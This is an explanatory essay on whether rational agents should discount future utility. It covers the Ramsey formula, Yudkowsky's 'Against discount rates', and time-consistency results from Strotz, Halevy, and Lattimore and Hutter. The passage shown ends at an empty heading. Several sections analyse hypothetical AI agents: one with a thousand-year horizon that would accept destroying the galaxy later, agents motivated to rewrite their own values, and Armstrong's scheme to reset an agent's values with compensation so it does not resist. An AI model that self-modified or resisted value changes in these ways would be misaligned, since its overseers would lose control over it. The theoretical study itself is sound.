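# Temporal discounting of utility: should a rational agent's ultimate values count the future for less?

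## Discounting money and discounting utility

Temporal discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. Almost everyone does this with money. They would rather have $1,000 today than $1,000 in ten years, and they have good reasons. Governments also do it when they weigh the cost of a regulation now against its benefits in thirty years.

The dispute over pure discounting is about the things people want money for. Suppose an hour of pain in forty years would hurt exactly as much as an hour of pain tomorrow, and is equally certain to happen. Is the later pain less bad just because it is later? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) offers the very rough generalisation that economists have mostly been willing to discount future well-being and philosophers have mostly refused. Some of the disagreement is only apparent,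 because "discount rate" can refer to money or to well-being, and a person can sensibly use a high rate for money and none for well-being.

### Utility and ultimate values

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is according to the values of the agent who is choosing. It isn't the same as money, or as pleasure unless pleasure is all the agent cares about. A father can assign high utility to his daughter's recovery even if he will never learn of it.

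An agent has an ultimate (or terminal) value when it wants something for its own sake, and an instrumental value when it wants something because that thing leads to something else it wants. Money is the standard example of an instrumental value. We can therefore infer rather little about an agent's ultimate values from its preference for early money, which may only reflect what the agent can do with money it gets sooner.

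The utility numbers have to do more than rank outcomes. Suppose plan A brings 4 units of utility now and 4 later, plan B brings 1 now and 9 later, and the agent counts later utility at 80%. Plan A totals 7.2 and plan B totals 8.2, so B is better. If we replace each number with its square root, the individual outcomes keep the same order, but plan A now totals 3.6 and plan B 3.4, so A is better. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) makes the general point that adding utilities across time requires a cardinal scale, one on which the gaps between numbers are meaningful, as they are with temperatures. Without such a scale, it would be unclear what "the same benefit, only later" means.

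### The discounted sum

A discount function, D(t), gives the weight that one unit of utility t years ahead has now, with D(0) = 1. To value a whole course of events, the agent multiplies the utility of each year, u(t), by the weight for that year and adds up the results:

U = Σ D(t)u(t)

The weight D(t) could equal 1 at every date, as Greaves observes in *Discounting for climate change*, so including it in the sum does not commit anyone to discounting. A constant weight of 1 expresses temporal neutrality, the view that equal amounts of utility count equally whenever they occur. However, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) point out in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* that the sum leaves no room for caring about the pattern of a life, such as preferring a steady life to a turbulent one with the same total.

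The discount rate is the share of weight lost per year. If the rate stays constant, the curve is exponential. At 5% a year, D(t) = 0.95^t, so the weight halves in about 13.5 years, halves again in the next 13.5, and is down to about 0.6% after a century. (Economists often divide by 1.05 each year instead, which leaves about 0.8% after a century. Nothing in the argument turns on the difference.)

Small changes in the discount rate can decide a choice. Suppose an agent can have 10 units of utility now or 15 units in ten years. At an annual rate of 5%, the later benefit has a present value of about 9 units, so the agent prefers the earlier one, but at 1% its present value is about 13.6 units and the agent prefers to wait.

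A hyperbolic curve has a rate that falls as one looks further ahead. Its simplest form is D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply the curve starts. With k = 0.05 it begins almost level with the exponential curve and ends up far above it:

| Years ahead | Exponential, 5% a year | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.952 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.667 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 0.286 |
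| 100 | 0.006 | 0.167 |
| 200 | 0.00004 | 0.091 |

The hyperbolic weight drops by 4.8% over the first year but by only 0.8% between years 100 and 101. Since the discount rate depends on how far off a benefit is, an agent with this curve can reverse its preference between two future benefits merely because both are now closer.

### Why a dollar now beats a dollar later

One reason the person wants her $1,000 today is inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1,000 in ten years will buy only what $744 buys now. Another reason, which would remain even if prices never changed, is that she can invest the money. At a 5% return, $1,000 today becomes about $1,629 in ten years. Sunstein and Rowell (2007), in *On Discounting Regulatory Benefits*, call investment the simplest reason for discounting money and say that everyone accepts it.

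She may also expect to be richer later, and a thousand dollars does more good for a medical student than for the surgeon she becomes. The money may also never reach her, because the person who promised it could go bankrupt or she could die first. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, gives the example of someone who cares less about income forty years away because there is a reasonable chance of being dead by then. If a benefit worth 10 units of utility has an 80% chance of arriving, its expected utility is 8 units. The probability accounts for the whole reduction, so D(t) can stay at 1.

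None of these reasons requires her to care less about later utility. When they explain her preference for early benefits, the discounting is derived. She has a pure time preference if, after accounting for all of them, she still gives utility less weight only because it comes later. Frederick and colleagues make the same distinction, using "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence and "time preference" for preferring immediate utility to delayed utility.

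The American economist Irving Fisher isolated part of this remainder in 1930. As Frederick and colleagues describe his analysis, pure time preference is the rate at which a person would trade next year's consumption for this year's if she had the same amount in both years. Equal consumption removes the effect of being richer later, so if risk is also set aside, any remaining preference for the earlier year is about the date.

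The difference between discounting money and discounting utility is easy to miss when the money is spent to save lives. Suppose regulators value a saved life at $8 million and discount at 10% a year. Then, as Sunstein and Rowell report, saving a life a century from now justifies spending only $581 today. The arithmetic is compound interest, since $581 growing at 10% a year becomes about $8 million in a century. But no fact about interest could establish that the later death matters only about one fourteen-thousandth as much as a death today. Sunstein and Rowell defend discounting here by arguing that regulators discount only the money people would pay to reduce a risk, never health or life itself.

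### The Ramsey formula

Economists usually separate pure time preference from the effect of growing wealth with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on consumption, that is, on the goods and services people use. The rate of pure time preference, δ (delta), is the discount rate on utility itself. The growth rate of average consumption is g, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When consumption rises by 1%, the utility of one more unit falls by about η%. Doubling someone's consumption therefore halves the good that an extra dollar does if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

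To see where the formula comes from, consider an agent who gives up one unit of consumption this year and invests it at a return of r. Next year the investment yields 1 + r units. People will be richer by then, so each unit does less good, by a proportion of about ηg. If the agent has a pure time preference, it also counts that good for less, by δ. The sacrifice breaks even when the return makes up for both losses, which is when r equals δ + ηg. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, note that the formula does not appear in Ramsey's paper. It follows from Ramsey's condition that, on the best savings plan, the utility of an extra unit of consumption falls each year at the rate of interest minus the rate of pure time preference.

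Now let δ = 0, η = 1.5 and g = 2%. The formula gives r = 0 + 1.5 × 2% = 3%. We can check this rate without the formula. At 2% growth, consumption doubles in about 35 years, and with η at 1.5, a doubling cuts the utility of an extra dollar's worth of consumption to about 35% of what it was. Discounting at 3% a year for 35 years also leaves about 35%. After a century, an extra dollar's worth of consumption gets only about 5% of its present weight, but a unit of utility still counts in full because the agent is neutral about time.

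The wealth term can also change sign. If the agent expected consumption to shrink by 1% a year, the same η would give r = −1.5%, and extra goods would count for more later, when people were poorer and needed them more. A positive δ would still raise r, whatever happened to the economy.

So a disagreement over "the discount rate" may have little to do with pure time preference. Greaves traces a famous dispute about climate policy, between Nicholas Stern's review for the British government (2007) and the economist William Nordhaus (2008), almost entirely to their discount rates of 1.4% and 5%. By her breakdown, Stern used δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%, while Nordhaus used 1%, 2 and 2%. The difference in δ accounts for only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between their rates. The rest comes from different views of growth and of how fast extra consumption loses its value. Greaves also lists a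 French official report of 2005 that used a δ of zero, close to Stern's, but arrived at an r of 4%, much closer to Nordhaus's.

Even Stern's 0.1% is strictly an allowance for risk, not a pure time preference. As Beard and Kaczmarek explain, it represents an assumed yearly chance of human extinction. Writers do not always reserve δ for pure time preference, so it helps to check what a given author includes in it.

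### Ramsey and Samuelson

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed no discounting of later enjoyments, because he thought such discounting "ethically indefensible", but he also worked out what would follow from a constant rate. He warned against confusing a discount rate for utility with one for money. Someone who can borrow and lend at interest must discount money at the interest rate, he argued, but her rate for utility may be quite different, since an extra pound does more or less for her as her spending changes. In his example, utility loses half its weight every hundred years, a rate of about 0.7% a year. In an earlier after-dinner talk to a private Cambridge society, he had cheerfully discounted the distant future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*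 (2023) favour the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was giving his personal rate in the talk and the rate for public decisions in the paper.

The discounted sum became standard in economics through a short 1937 article by the American economist Paul Samuelson. Earlier writers had traced impatience to many motives, including the uncertainty of life, the attraction of immediate pleasure and the difficulty of imagining future wants. Samuelson combined these into a single constant rate, ρ (rho). In the yearly version that economists now use, utility k years ahead gets the weight D(k) = (1/(1 + ρ))^k. Fievet shows that Samuelson's aim was to measure utility, and that he used choices over time as a means to that end. Samuelson was not trying to say how people ought to choose. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum, and he wrote that "any connection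 between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed".

Economists adopted the model anyway, to describe behaviour and to guide public policy. Frederick and colleagues attribute its success largely to its simplicity and its similarity to the compound-interest formula, rather than to research showing that it was true. Its popularity is therefore poor evidence that a rational agent has a positive δ.

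### The question about δ

Suppose two people both give a benefit a century away about 0.6% of the weight of the same benefit now. The first thinks each year brings a 5% chance of something happening that would prevent the benefit, while the second discounts it because it is a century away. If both became convinced that the benefit was certain to arrive and would be just as large in utility as it would be today, the first would raise its weight to 100%, but the second would leave it at 0.6% because it would still be a century away.

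Everyone agrees that the first person could be rational. The dispute is over whether the second person, whose ultimate values include a positive δ, could be rational too. She need only claim that reason permits her discount, not that everyone should share it.

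## Yudkowsky's essay against discount rates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, published *Against discount rates* as a short blog post on January 21, 2008. He argues that caring less about a benefit only because it is a century away discriminates against the people who would receive it.

Yudkowsky objects to a positive δ, a discount on utility itself, but not to derived discounting. He begins the essay by saying that inflation, the returns forgone on other investments and the risk of catastrophe produce only a "pseudo-discount rate", and near the end he adds that he has nothing against Treasury bonds.

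Some readers missed the exemption. One objected that a dollar now is better because a promise of $1.10 next year may never be kept, and another pointed him back to the essay's first sentence. But Yudkowsky isn't entirely careful about the exemption either. He presents 5% as the rate that "standard economics" assumes, but that is usually a rate for goods. Nordhaus's 5% contained a δ of only 1%. Yudkowsky also ends by opposing the use of a 5% rate, compounded over a century, to value work against global catastrophes. That follows only if the 5% isn't an estimate of risk. Under Yudkowsky's own exemption, someone who believed that civilisation had a 5% chance of ending each year would be right to compound it.

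### The comparison with discrimination

Yudkowsky compares a poor family that could have clean water in 2008 with a similar family that could have it in 2009. Treating the first family's water as fundamentally 5% more important seems to him "pure discrimination", as much as favouring white people over black people.

The comparison works only if a date, like a skin colour, is no reason in itself to give someone's welfare more weight. A defender of δ denies this about dates, so the comparison expresses Yudkowsky's view without giving her much reason to share it. He tries to add one by suggesting that people alive now find a discount easy to accept because it makes them the most valuable people in the present and future, and that they wouldn't like it if people who counted for more were still around.

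In a later online discussion of the essay, one participant said Yudkowsky should have asked whether a decision maker in 2007 should be 5% more interested in the 2008 problem than in the 2009 problem. He thought she should, because she would have another year to deal with the 2009 problem. As another participant replied, that is a reason about planning, and it has nothing to do with pure time preference. But the first participant's question does separate how much a family matters from how much a decision maker should care about it now, and a discounter can use that distinction. She can say that neither family matters more than the other, but that her own concern weakens with distance in time, and that in 2009 she will care fully about the 2009 family.

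The philosopher Craig Callender, in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?* (2022), makes the same distinction between wanting something earlier and wanting it closer to the present. Suppose someone in 2020 chooses a small reward in 2021 over a larger one in 2022. She probably has no special attachment to 2021 and chose it because it was only a year away. Giving more weight to a reward because it is closer resembles caring most about the people nearest to you. That may or may not be defensible, but it doesn't rank people by when they live.

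### Letting 5% compound

Yudkowsky works out what a 5% annual discount implies as it compounds. At that rate, he says, sparing one person torture today would justify torturing 168 people in a hundred years, or a googol people (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) in 4,490 years. A civilisation spread across the Milky Way 100,000 years from now would get a weight of 10^-2,227 relative to our planet today.

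Yudkowsky's arithmetic holds up. After a century the weight 0.95^t falls to 0.00592, so 168 victims then would together weigh 0.995 times as much as one victim now, and 169 would weigh slightly more than one. The weight first falls below one part in a googol in year 4,490. The Milky Way figure should be closer to 2.3 × 10^-2,228, because Yudkowsky dropped a fraction from the exponent, but the error probably doesn't affect his argument.

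All these numbers come from multiplying the weight of utility by 0.95 each year. His example of the two families suggests a slightly different rule, since making the earlier water "5% more important" would mean dividing by 1.05 each year. The table compares both rules with Ramsey's illustrative rate, which halves the weight every century.

| | Multiply by 0.95 a year | Divide by 1.05 a year | Halve every century |
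|---|---|---|---|
| Victims in 100 years who balance one today | about 169 | about 132 | 2 |
| Years until one victim today outweighs a googol | 4,490 | 4,720 | 33,220 |
| Weight after 100,000 years | about 10^-2,228 | about 10^-2,119 | about 10^-301 |

These cases don't show that someone who accepts the discount contradicts herself. If she really thinks later suffering counts for less at 5% a year, the trade involving 168 victims follows from compounding that rate. The argument depends on her being more certain that this trade is monstrous than that the discount is reasonable. Most people probably are, especially those who agreed to 5% because it sounded small.

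She could adopt a lower rate. At Ramsey's rate, one victim today would balance two in a century, which is far less shocking. But the galactic civilisation would still have almost no weight, so a lower rate only postpones the problem. Changing the shape of the curve helps more. Under the hyperbolic function D(t) = 1/(1 + 0.05t), one victim today balances six in a century, and the Milky Way civilisation keeps about one five-thousandth of its weight. Yudkowsky argues, however, that any curve other than an exponential puts an agent in conflict with its future selves.

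Yudkowsky doesn't consider another way to keep a discount rate, which is to apply it only to one's own later pleasures and pains. All his examples concern what happens to other people, so someone who discounts this way can agree with him about the 168 victims.

### The agent that plans a thousand years ahead

Designers of artificial agents sometimes discount for a mathematical reason. Lattimore and Hutter's *Time Consistent Discounting* describes an agent that may live forever and tries to maximise the sum of its rewards. Discounting keeps that sum finite and also makes the agent value current rewards more than later ones.

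Yudkowsky reports meeting would-be builders of artificial general intelligence who deal with the infinite future more bluntly, by stopping the agent's planning after a thousand years. In effect, D(t) is 1 for a thousand years and 0 from then on. This agent gives year 1 and year 999 the same weight, so it isn't impatient in the usual way. But Yudkowsky points out that it would be willing to take an action that blew up the galaxy, as long as the explosion came at least 1,001 years later.

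One commenter thought the cut-off would work better than that. Suppose the agent is trying to give human beings the world they want. People alive in year 1,000 won't want to live in a galaxy that is about to explode, so even an agent that cares only about the first thousand years has a reason to prevent a disaster just after them.

This is a good reply to the example, but it leaves most of the problem in place. People born after the cut-off have no weight of their own, so they get protection only because earlier people happen to care about them or about staying alive themselves. If the agent counts only how people feel, it can do just as well by keeping the earlier people ignorant of the explosion. And if the explosion is due in year 50,000, people in year 1,000 may be only mildly troubled by it, and the agent will then accept it in exchange for anything they care about slightly more.

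It also matters whether the cut-off is a fixed date or always lies a thousand years ahead. If it moves, an explosion the agent has set for 1,001 years from now will fall within it next year, and the agent will then want to undo what it did. A commenter discussing a similar agent, whose concern fell to half after one year and to nothing after a hundred, noticed that it would want to rewrite itself, because its present values favor a successor that keeps measuring from today over one that measures from a later date. So an agent that could change its own values would replace a moving cut-off with a fixed one, which would remove the apparent safety advantage of a moving one.

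Yudkowsky's deeper complaint is that the builders are choosing values to suit their mathematics. One reader, who suspected that the passage was about him, said he had only suggested a bounded utility function, which puts a ceiling on how good any outcome can be. Yudkowsky condemned that too, arguing that a person whose own utility has no ceiling shouldn't build an AI whose utility has one. Another commenter asked how he knew that anyone's utility was unbounded, which seems a fair question. His principle that builders should give an AI their own values is sensible for builders who care about year 1,001. But it can't show that an agent with a thousand-year horizon is irrational, because a builder who sincerely didn't care about anything later would be copying her own values faithfully.

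### Burning a billion people to save Giordano Bruno

Under a discount, people alive today always count for more than those who come after them. Yudkowsky removes that advantage by applying the discount to the past, so that earlier people count for more than those alive today. In 1600 the authorities in Rome burned the philosopher Giordano Bruno at the stake. At 5% a year over the 408 years between his death and the essay, his death counts as much as 1,226,786,652 deaths in 2008. Yudkowsky concludes that if you wouldn't burn that many living people to save Bruno, you don't have a 5% discount rate in your pure preferences.

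Dividing by 1.05 for each year reduces the figure to about 442 million. Ramsey's rate reduces it to 17, which few people would accept either. A commenter complained that using Bruno made the conclusion "unduly easy" to accept, and said he had to imagine a random peasant dying of pneumonia instead to feel the force of the example.

The usual formula defines t as a number of years ahead, so it doesn't require the discounter to put in −408. But an exponential discounter who keeps ranking events the same way as time passes must give past events more weight the further back they are. Suppose she lives in 1600 and discounts at 5% a year. She thinks that one death in her own time is as bad as about 1.2 billion in 2008. If she lives until 2008, learns nothing new and still ranks the same events in the same way, she must think that Bruno's death outweighs the deaths of a billion of her contemporaries.

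Callender shows in general terms why this happens. An exponential discounter's preference between two outcomes depends only on how good each one is and how far apart they are in time, not on when she compares them. If we apply the same rule to the past, she values it more than the present, and values the remote past most of all. As he says, this is roughly the opposite of how people feel.

So the Bruno example is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that earlier events matter more, whatever the date is now, but much less of a problem for someone whose concern fades with distance from the present. Yudkowsky should therefore conclude only that someone who refuses the trade doesn't apply a 5% exponential discount across every date in history.

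The discounter might also decline to give the past any weight, as one participant in the later discussion did. He said that he assigns utilities in 2014 to make decisions in 2014, and that no such decision can affect what happened in 2012. Past utility is therefore the same whichever option he chooses, so it cancels out of every comparison. This is correct for ordinary choices, but Yudkowsky is asking what we would choose if we could affect the past, and it would be strange for someone's ultimate values to contain no answer.

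The economist Robin Hanson commented on the essay that we can still give the dead some of what they wanted, such as being remembered and revered, but that we do little of it. If the exponential discount also extended into the past, giving earlier times more weight, one neglected wish from 1600 would outweigh the equally strong wishes of a billion living people, and nobody behaves as if that were true.

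### A weight that falls in both directions

The obvious alternative is to reduce the weight by 5% for each year from the present, in either direction. Bruno's death then gets less than a billionth of the weight of a death in 2008, so the discounter would not burn anyone in 2008 to save him. But she would now let more than a billion people burn in 1600 to save one person in 2008. That is just as horrible as Yudkowsky's version, though someone who has already agreed to the torture of 168 people in the next century has no new reason to object to it.

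She could go further and give the past no weight. *What Time-travel Teaches Us About Future-Bias* calls this absolute future-bias, and notes that various writers think people have it and that being biased towards the future is at least rationally permissible. A discounter of this kind who could travel back to 1600 wouldn't accept even a scratch to save Bruno.

Giving the most weight to the present creates a separate problem, because the discounter ranks two events differently once both are in the past. Suppose a woman discounts both the past and the future at 5% a year and is deciding whether to enjoy something at 30 or at 60. At 30, she gives a unit of utility now 4.7 times the weight of a unit at 60. At 70, she gives 4.7 times as much weight to a unit at 60 as to a unit at 30, because 60 is more recent. She has learned nothing in between that would explain the change. Callender concludes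 that nobody can discount the past in this way and remain time consistent.

In practice she may never notice, since at 70 she can't move the enjoyment. Economists usually ignore the past for this reason. Callender thinks the past matters more often than they suppose. His example is a plumber who cares less about work once it is finished, so a customer may be able to get a lower price by negotiating after the job.

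The changing ranking also weakens a popular defence of discounting. One of Yudkowsky's commenters argued that if the interest rate is 5%, people are willing to give up $1.05 next year for $1 today. On this defence, it can't be absurd to apply the rate consumers choose for themselves to a poor family's water. But interest rates also reflect growing wealth, so they don't reveal δ. Caplin and Leahy raise another objection in *The Social Discount Rate* (2004). They argue that the standard practice of using the market rate for public investments, out of respect for private preferences, rests "on faith, not on logic". It would be justified only if people's preferences over all choices, including past ones, stayed the same over time.

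The woman in the example shows what goes wrong when they don't. The market reflects the choice she makes at 30. By 70 she wishes she had saved more, but she has no way to trade on that wish. If a planner gives her views at both ages equal weight, the two sets of weights add up to 1.13 for a unit at 30 and 0.81 for a unit at 60. The earlier unit then counts for only 1.4 times as much as the later one, a discount of about 1.1% a year instead of 5%. (A real calculation would include all her other ages too.) Caplin and Leahy likewise conclude that, under conditions they consider more reasonable than the standard ones, policy makers should be more patient than private citizens.

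The discounter can reply that when she chooses at 30, only her values at 30 count. Caplin and Leahy's result doesn't require her to give weight to her older self's values. But if she gives this reply, she can no longer say that public policy must adopt her present rate because it expresses what she wants, since it expresses only what she wants at 30.

### The time machine

Yudkowsky wrote the essay because Carl Shulman, in conversation, had suggested an argument against discounting that Yudkowsky believed was new. Shulman argued that an AI with a 5% discount rate would have a nearly infinite incentive to use all its resources to attempt time travel, perhaps by searching for wormholes that lead to the past.

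Like the Bruno example, this one assumes that the weight on utility keeps growing exponentially into the past. Suppose the agent can either have one unit of utility today for certain or try to deliver one unit T years ago. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds 0.95^T. For a target about 900 years back, a chance of 10^-20 is enough. The weight grows tenfold with about every 45 additional years, so a chance ten times smaller is then enough. Unless the chance falls by at least 5% for each extra year, the agent should always aim further back.

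One commenter doubted that an AI would bother trying to reach the past if it knew how hopeless the attempt was, particularly since a discounter is in a hurry to get other things done. But to ignore the prospect of reaching a date 2,000 years ago, the agent would have to put its chance of success below about 3 × 10^-45, and few of us are that certain about physics.

Stuart Armstrong's *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* contains a version that doesn't need any weight above 1. Suppose an agent discounts utility by 10% a year, counting from the day it starts work, and puts the probability of time travel at 0.1%. After 70 years, utility has roughly 0.1% of its starting weight. From about then on, the agent does best by searching for a way back to the beginning and doing everything there. On its first day, it already wanted its later self to do this, so its preferences haven't changed.

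This seems a better argument than Shulman's, because it uses only the part of the curve that every exponential discounter accepts. But it requires the agent to keep measuring the discount from its first day. If the weight always peaks at the current moment, the past never looks more valuable than the present, and the agent has no such reason to go back. Armstrong proposes that designers create this situation artificially by repeatedly resetting the agent's values so that the past counts for little, and compensating it in utility for each change so that it has no reason to resist. He admits that this isn't a perfect cure, since the agent could still create helpers to research time travel and bring extra resources back to the present.

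His readers found the probability of 0.1% absurd. One said it was too high by at least hundreds of orders of magnitude. Armstrong answered that, for most low probabilities, exponential discounting will eventually make up the difference. At 5% a year, an agent can offset a hundred orders of magnitude by considering events 4,490 years further away, the same period that made one torture victim count as much as a googol. Another reader made the better point that what matters is how much an extra hour of research would raise the chance of success, not whether someone may succeed one day. That is right, and it makes the relevant probability much smaller. But exponential discounting can overwhelm that smaller probability too, unless the probability shrinks just as fast with distance.

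Other commenters argued that an agent with no discount would also have an enormous incentive to look for a time machine if it wanted a great deal of wealth. If its resources grow at 5% a year, anything it takes back 900 years will have grown by a factor of about 10^19 by today.

The two incentives differ. Growth must eventually stop because the matter and energy within reach are limited, while the weight on the past has no upper limit. Easy time travel might also end the gains from compounding. Reinganum's *Is time travel impossible?* (1986) offers a "financial proof" that it is. People who could travel freely between dates could deposit money, collect the interest in the future and repeat this until interest rates fell to zero. A neutral agent would then gain nothing by depositing early, but an agent with an exponential pure time preference would still want to move every benefit to the earliest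 date it could reach.

One commenter added that if time travel eliminated opportunity costs, an altruist would want to spend heavily on it. That seems true, so the discounter looks irrational because of her reason for seeking a time machine, not because she seeks one. She would give up almost anything to move a benefit from 2008 to 1100, although it would do nobody any more good then.

The most awkward reply for Yudkowsky came from a commenter who asked whether the "big freeze", the distant time when usable energy may run out, would give an AI with no discount rate an infinite incentive to spend everything on escaping the universe. Even a minute chance of an endless good future would outweigh any finite benefit today. The commenter compared this to Pascal's Mugging, a puzzle in which a tiny probability of a gigantic payoff dominates all of an agent's decisions, and suggested discounting as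 a way to avoid it.

If an obsession with remote possibilities counts against the backwards exponential, it must also count against neutrality about an endless future. The neutral agent has a better reason for its obsession, since escaping the freeze would add good lives that would otherwise never exist, whereas the time traveller may only change when people receive benefits they would have had anyway. But both agents would still neglect the people alive now.

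## Whether a discounting agent stays consistent over time

A discounter who dislikes how little weight a rate of 5% a year gives to events thousands of years away can switch to a hyperbolic curve, which gives them much more. Yudkowsky objects that any curve except an exponential will give her "time-inconsistent goals". He says her preferences will reverse as time passes, even if she learns nothing new, and she will have to fight her future selves. He is right that most hyperbolic discounters are open to such reversals. It is much less clear that they have to fight their future selves, or that the reversals bear on whether the discount rate should be zero.

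### How a preference reverses

An agent who discounts by the steep hyperbolic curve D(t) = 1/(1 + t), with t in years, will choose 10 units of utility now over 15 in a year, because the later 15 are worth only 7.5 to her now. If both benefits are ten years further off, the 10 units are worth 10/11, or 0.91, and the 15 are worth 15/12, or 1.25, so she plans to wait for the 15. But once ten years have passed, she can have the 10 immediately while the 15 are still a year away, so she takes the 10.

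She can work out in advance when she will change her mind. When the smaller benefit is one year away, she values both at 5 units, and from then on she prefers the smaller one. She won't reverse every choice, though. If the later benefit were 25 units instead of 15, she would prefer it at any distance.

An exponential discounter never reverses in this way, however steeply she discounts. At 5% a year, 15 units a year later count as 14.25, which is more than the 10, so she waits. At 40% a year, they count as 9, so she takes the 10. At either rate, she makes the same choice whether the options are a day or a century away.

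### Strotz's theorem

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked when a person who keeps reconsidering her plan will stick to it. He considered a consumer who has a fixed stock of goods to spread over a period and faces no risk. He found that when the weight she gives to a date depends only on how far away it is, she will always stick to her plan only if her discount function is exponential.

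The proof is short if time comes in years. Today she gives year t the weight D(t) and the following year the weight D(t + 1). When year t arrives, it will have the weight D(0), which is 1, and the following year will have D(1). She is sure to divide things between the two years as she planned only if their relative weight hasn't changed:

D(t + 1)/D(t) = D(1)/D(0) = D(1)

If this number is k, then D(1) = k, D(2) = k × k, and in general D(t) = k^t, an exponential curve. With D(t) = 1/(1 + t), the ratio is 1/2 for the first year but 11/12 between years 10 and 11, which is why the agent above was much more patient about the distant choice.

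The theorem assumes that the weight an agent gives a future date depends only on how far away it is. Strotz contrasts this with weights that depend on the date itself, using the example of a glass of champagne next September 26. He might care about it more as the day gets closer, or he might give that day extra weight because it is his birthday. That extra weight is the same in March as in August, so it gives him no reason to revise his plans.

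### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three properties of preferences. Preferences are stationary if postponing two benefits by the same amount of time never changes which one the agent prefers today. They are time invariant if her ranking of benefits, each described by how long she must wait for it, doesn't depend on when she is asked. For example, if she prefers $100 immediately to $105 a week later, she will prefer the same option when offered that choice next year. They are time consistent if her ranking of two benefits with fixed dates doesn't change as the dates approach.

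Any two of time invariance, time consistency and stationarity imply the third. Suppose an agent is time invariant and time consistent, and prefers 10 units now to 15 in a year. By invariance, in ten years she will still prefer 10 units at once to 15 a year later. By consistency, she must already prefer 10 units in ten years to 15 in eleven. Delaying both benefits by the same amount therefore doesn't change her preference, which is what stationarity requires.

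| Agent | Stationary | Time invariant | Time consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts at 5% a year all her life | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses 1/(1 + t), counting from the present | No | Yes | No |
| Uses 1/(1 + t), always counting from 2020 | No | No | Yes |
| Discounts at 1% until she turns 40, then at 10% | Yes | No | No |

Researchers have often asked people on a single day about a near choice and a distant one, and treated different answers as a sign of inconsistency. That inference depends on time invariance, which Halevy tested by asking the same people again later. His subjects were first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia, who already had to attend weekly tutorials, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort. At the start, each student made a series of choices between $100 that day and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, and between $100 in four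 weeks and the same range of amounts in five weeks. Four weeks later, they again chose between $100 that day and those amounts a week later. They also made all these choices with a tenth of the money. The sum at which a student began to prefer waiting measured her impatience.

Of the 117 students whose choices Halevy analysed, 56 (48%) were time consistent in the $100 choices. The share rises to 60% if we ignore one-dollar differences. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 25 had stationary preferences, so questions asked only at the start would not have revealed their inconsistency. Only 12 were time invariant but not stationary, and just 3 of those were more impatient about immediate money than about distant money, the pattern the hyperbolic curve predicts. In a second experiment, Halevy didn't tell the 59 students in advance that they would choose again. Of these students, 42% were consistent,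 or 56% ignoring one-dollar differences.

These results concern money over a few weeks, so they tell us little about δ. Some of the students may have been short of cash. In the main experiment, 25 of them took every immediate payment in at least one of the $100 lists, and only 4 of those were time invariant. But the experiment shows that we can't infer inconsistency just because someone is more patient about distant choices. Halevy's example is a student who doubts at first that the experimenter will pay. If the money is still on offer in four weeks, she may be happy to wait another week for more, as she planned all along. A danger of unknown size can similarly produce a hyperbolic curve.

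The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, adds a case that involves neither risk nor discounting. Someone likes wine occasionally but not two days running. She had none yesterday and knows she will have some in nine days. She can reasonably want wine today but not in ten days, and on the tenth day she will agree with her earlier self. Schwarz argues that Halevy's definitions leave out such people because they rest on the assumption that the value of a benefit at one date doesn't depend on what comes before or after. The discounted sum rests on the same assumption, so his objection doesn't defend a hyperbolic discounter against the charge of inconsistency. But it does mean that a ranking can change with the date for reasons unrelated to impatience.

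### Weights that belong to dates

An agent can discount along any curve, exponential or not, and still avoid reversals if it gives weights to dates and keeps them. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent whose discount function may change with age is time consistent exactly when, at each later time, its weights for all the remaining dates are the same multiple of the weights it first gave those dates. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change how the agent ranks its plans.

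An agent with a fixed cut-off date never reverses a preference, but one with a moving cut-off may do so constantly. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent with a moving cut-off that gives full weight to the current step and the next, and none to anything later. It can collect only one reward, which is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At the first step it decides to wait for the 2/3. At the second it decides to wait for the 3/4. Because it makes the same choice at every step, it waits forever and never collects the reward.

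An exponential discounter who discounts by 5% per step would collect 4/5 at the fourth step. However, this example doesn't favour neutrality, because with no last step, an agent that weighted every step equally would also always do better by waiting one more step. It would be perfectly consistent and still have no best time to stop.

Small departures from consistency do less harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent's loss, judged by its original values, can't be much larger than the total change in its discount weights from one step to the next. So rounding errors in an exponential discount won't cause anything like endless waiting.

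The choice between moving and fixed weights also matters when a planner combines the preferences of different people. Jackson and Yariv argue in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that if people differ in their time preferences, any efficient method of combining their preferences is time inconsistent unless it makes one person a dictator. In their laboratory experiments, fewer than 2% of participants acting as social planners were consistent.

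Suppose one citizen discounts at 1% a year and another at 10%, and the planner averages their weights. The average falls by 5.5% in the first year but by only about 1.1% between years 50 and 51, much as a hyperbolic curve would. If the planner calculates a new average each year, starting again from equal weights, she will reverse some of her decisions. If she instead keeps her original average, she will be consistent, by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem. Jackson and Yariv's conclusion therefore relies on time invariance. The drawback of keeping the original average is that after fifty years the impatient citizen's utility would count for less than a hundredth as much as the patient citizen's.

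### Paying twice for the same choice

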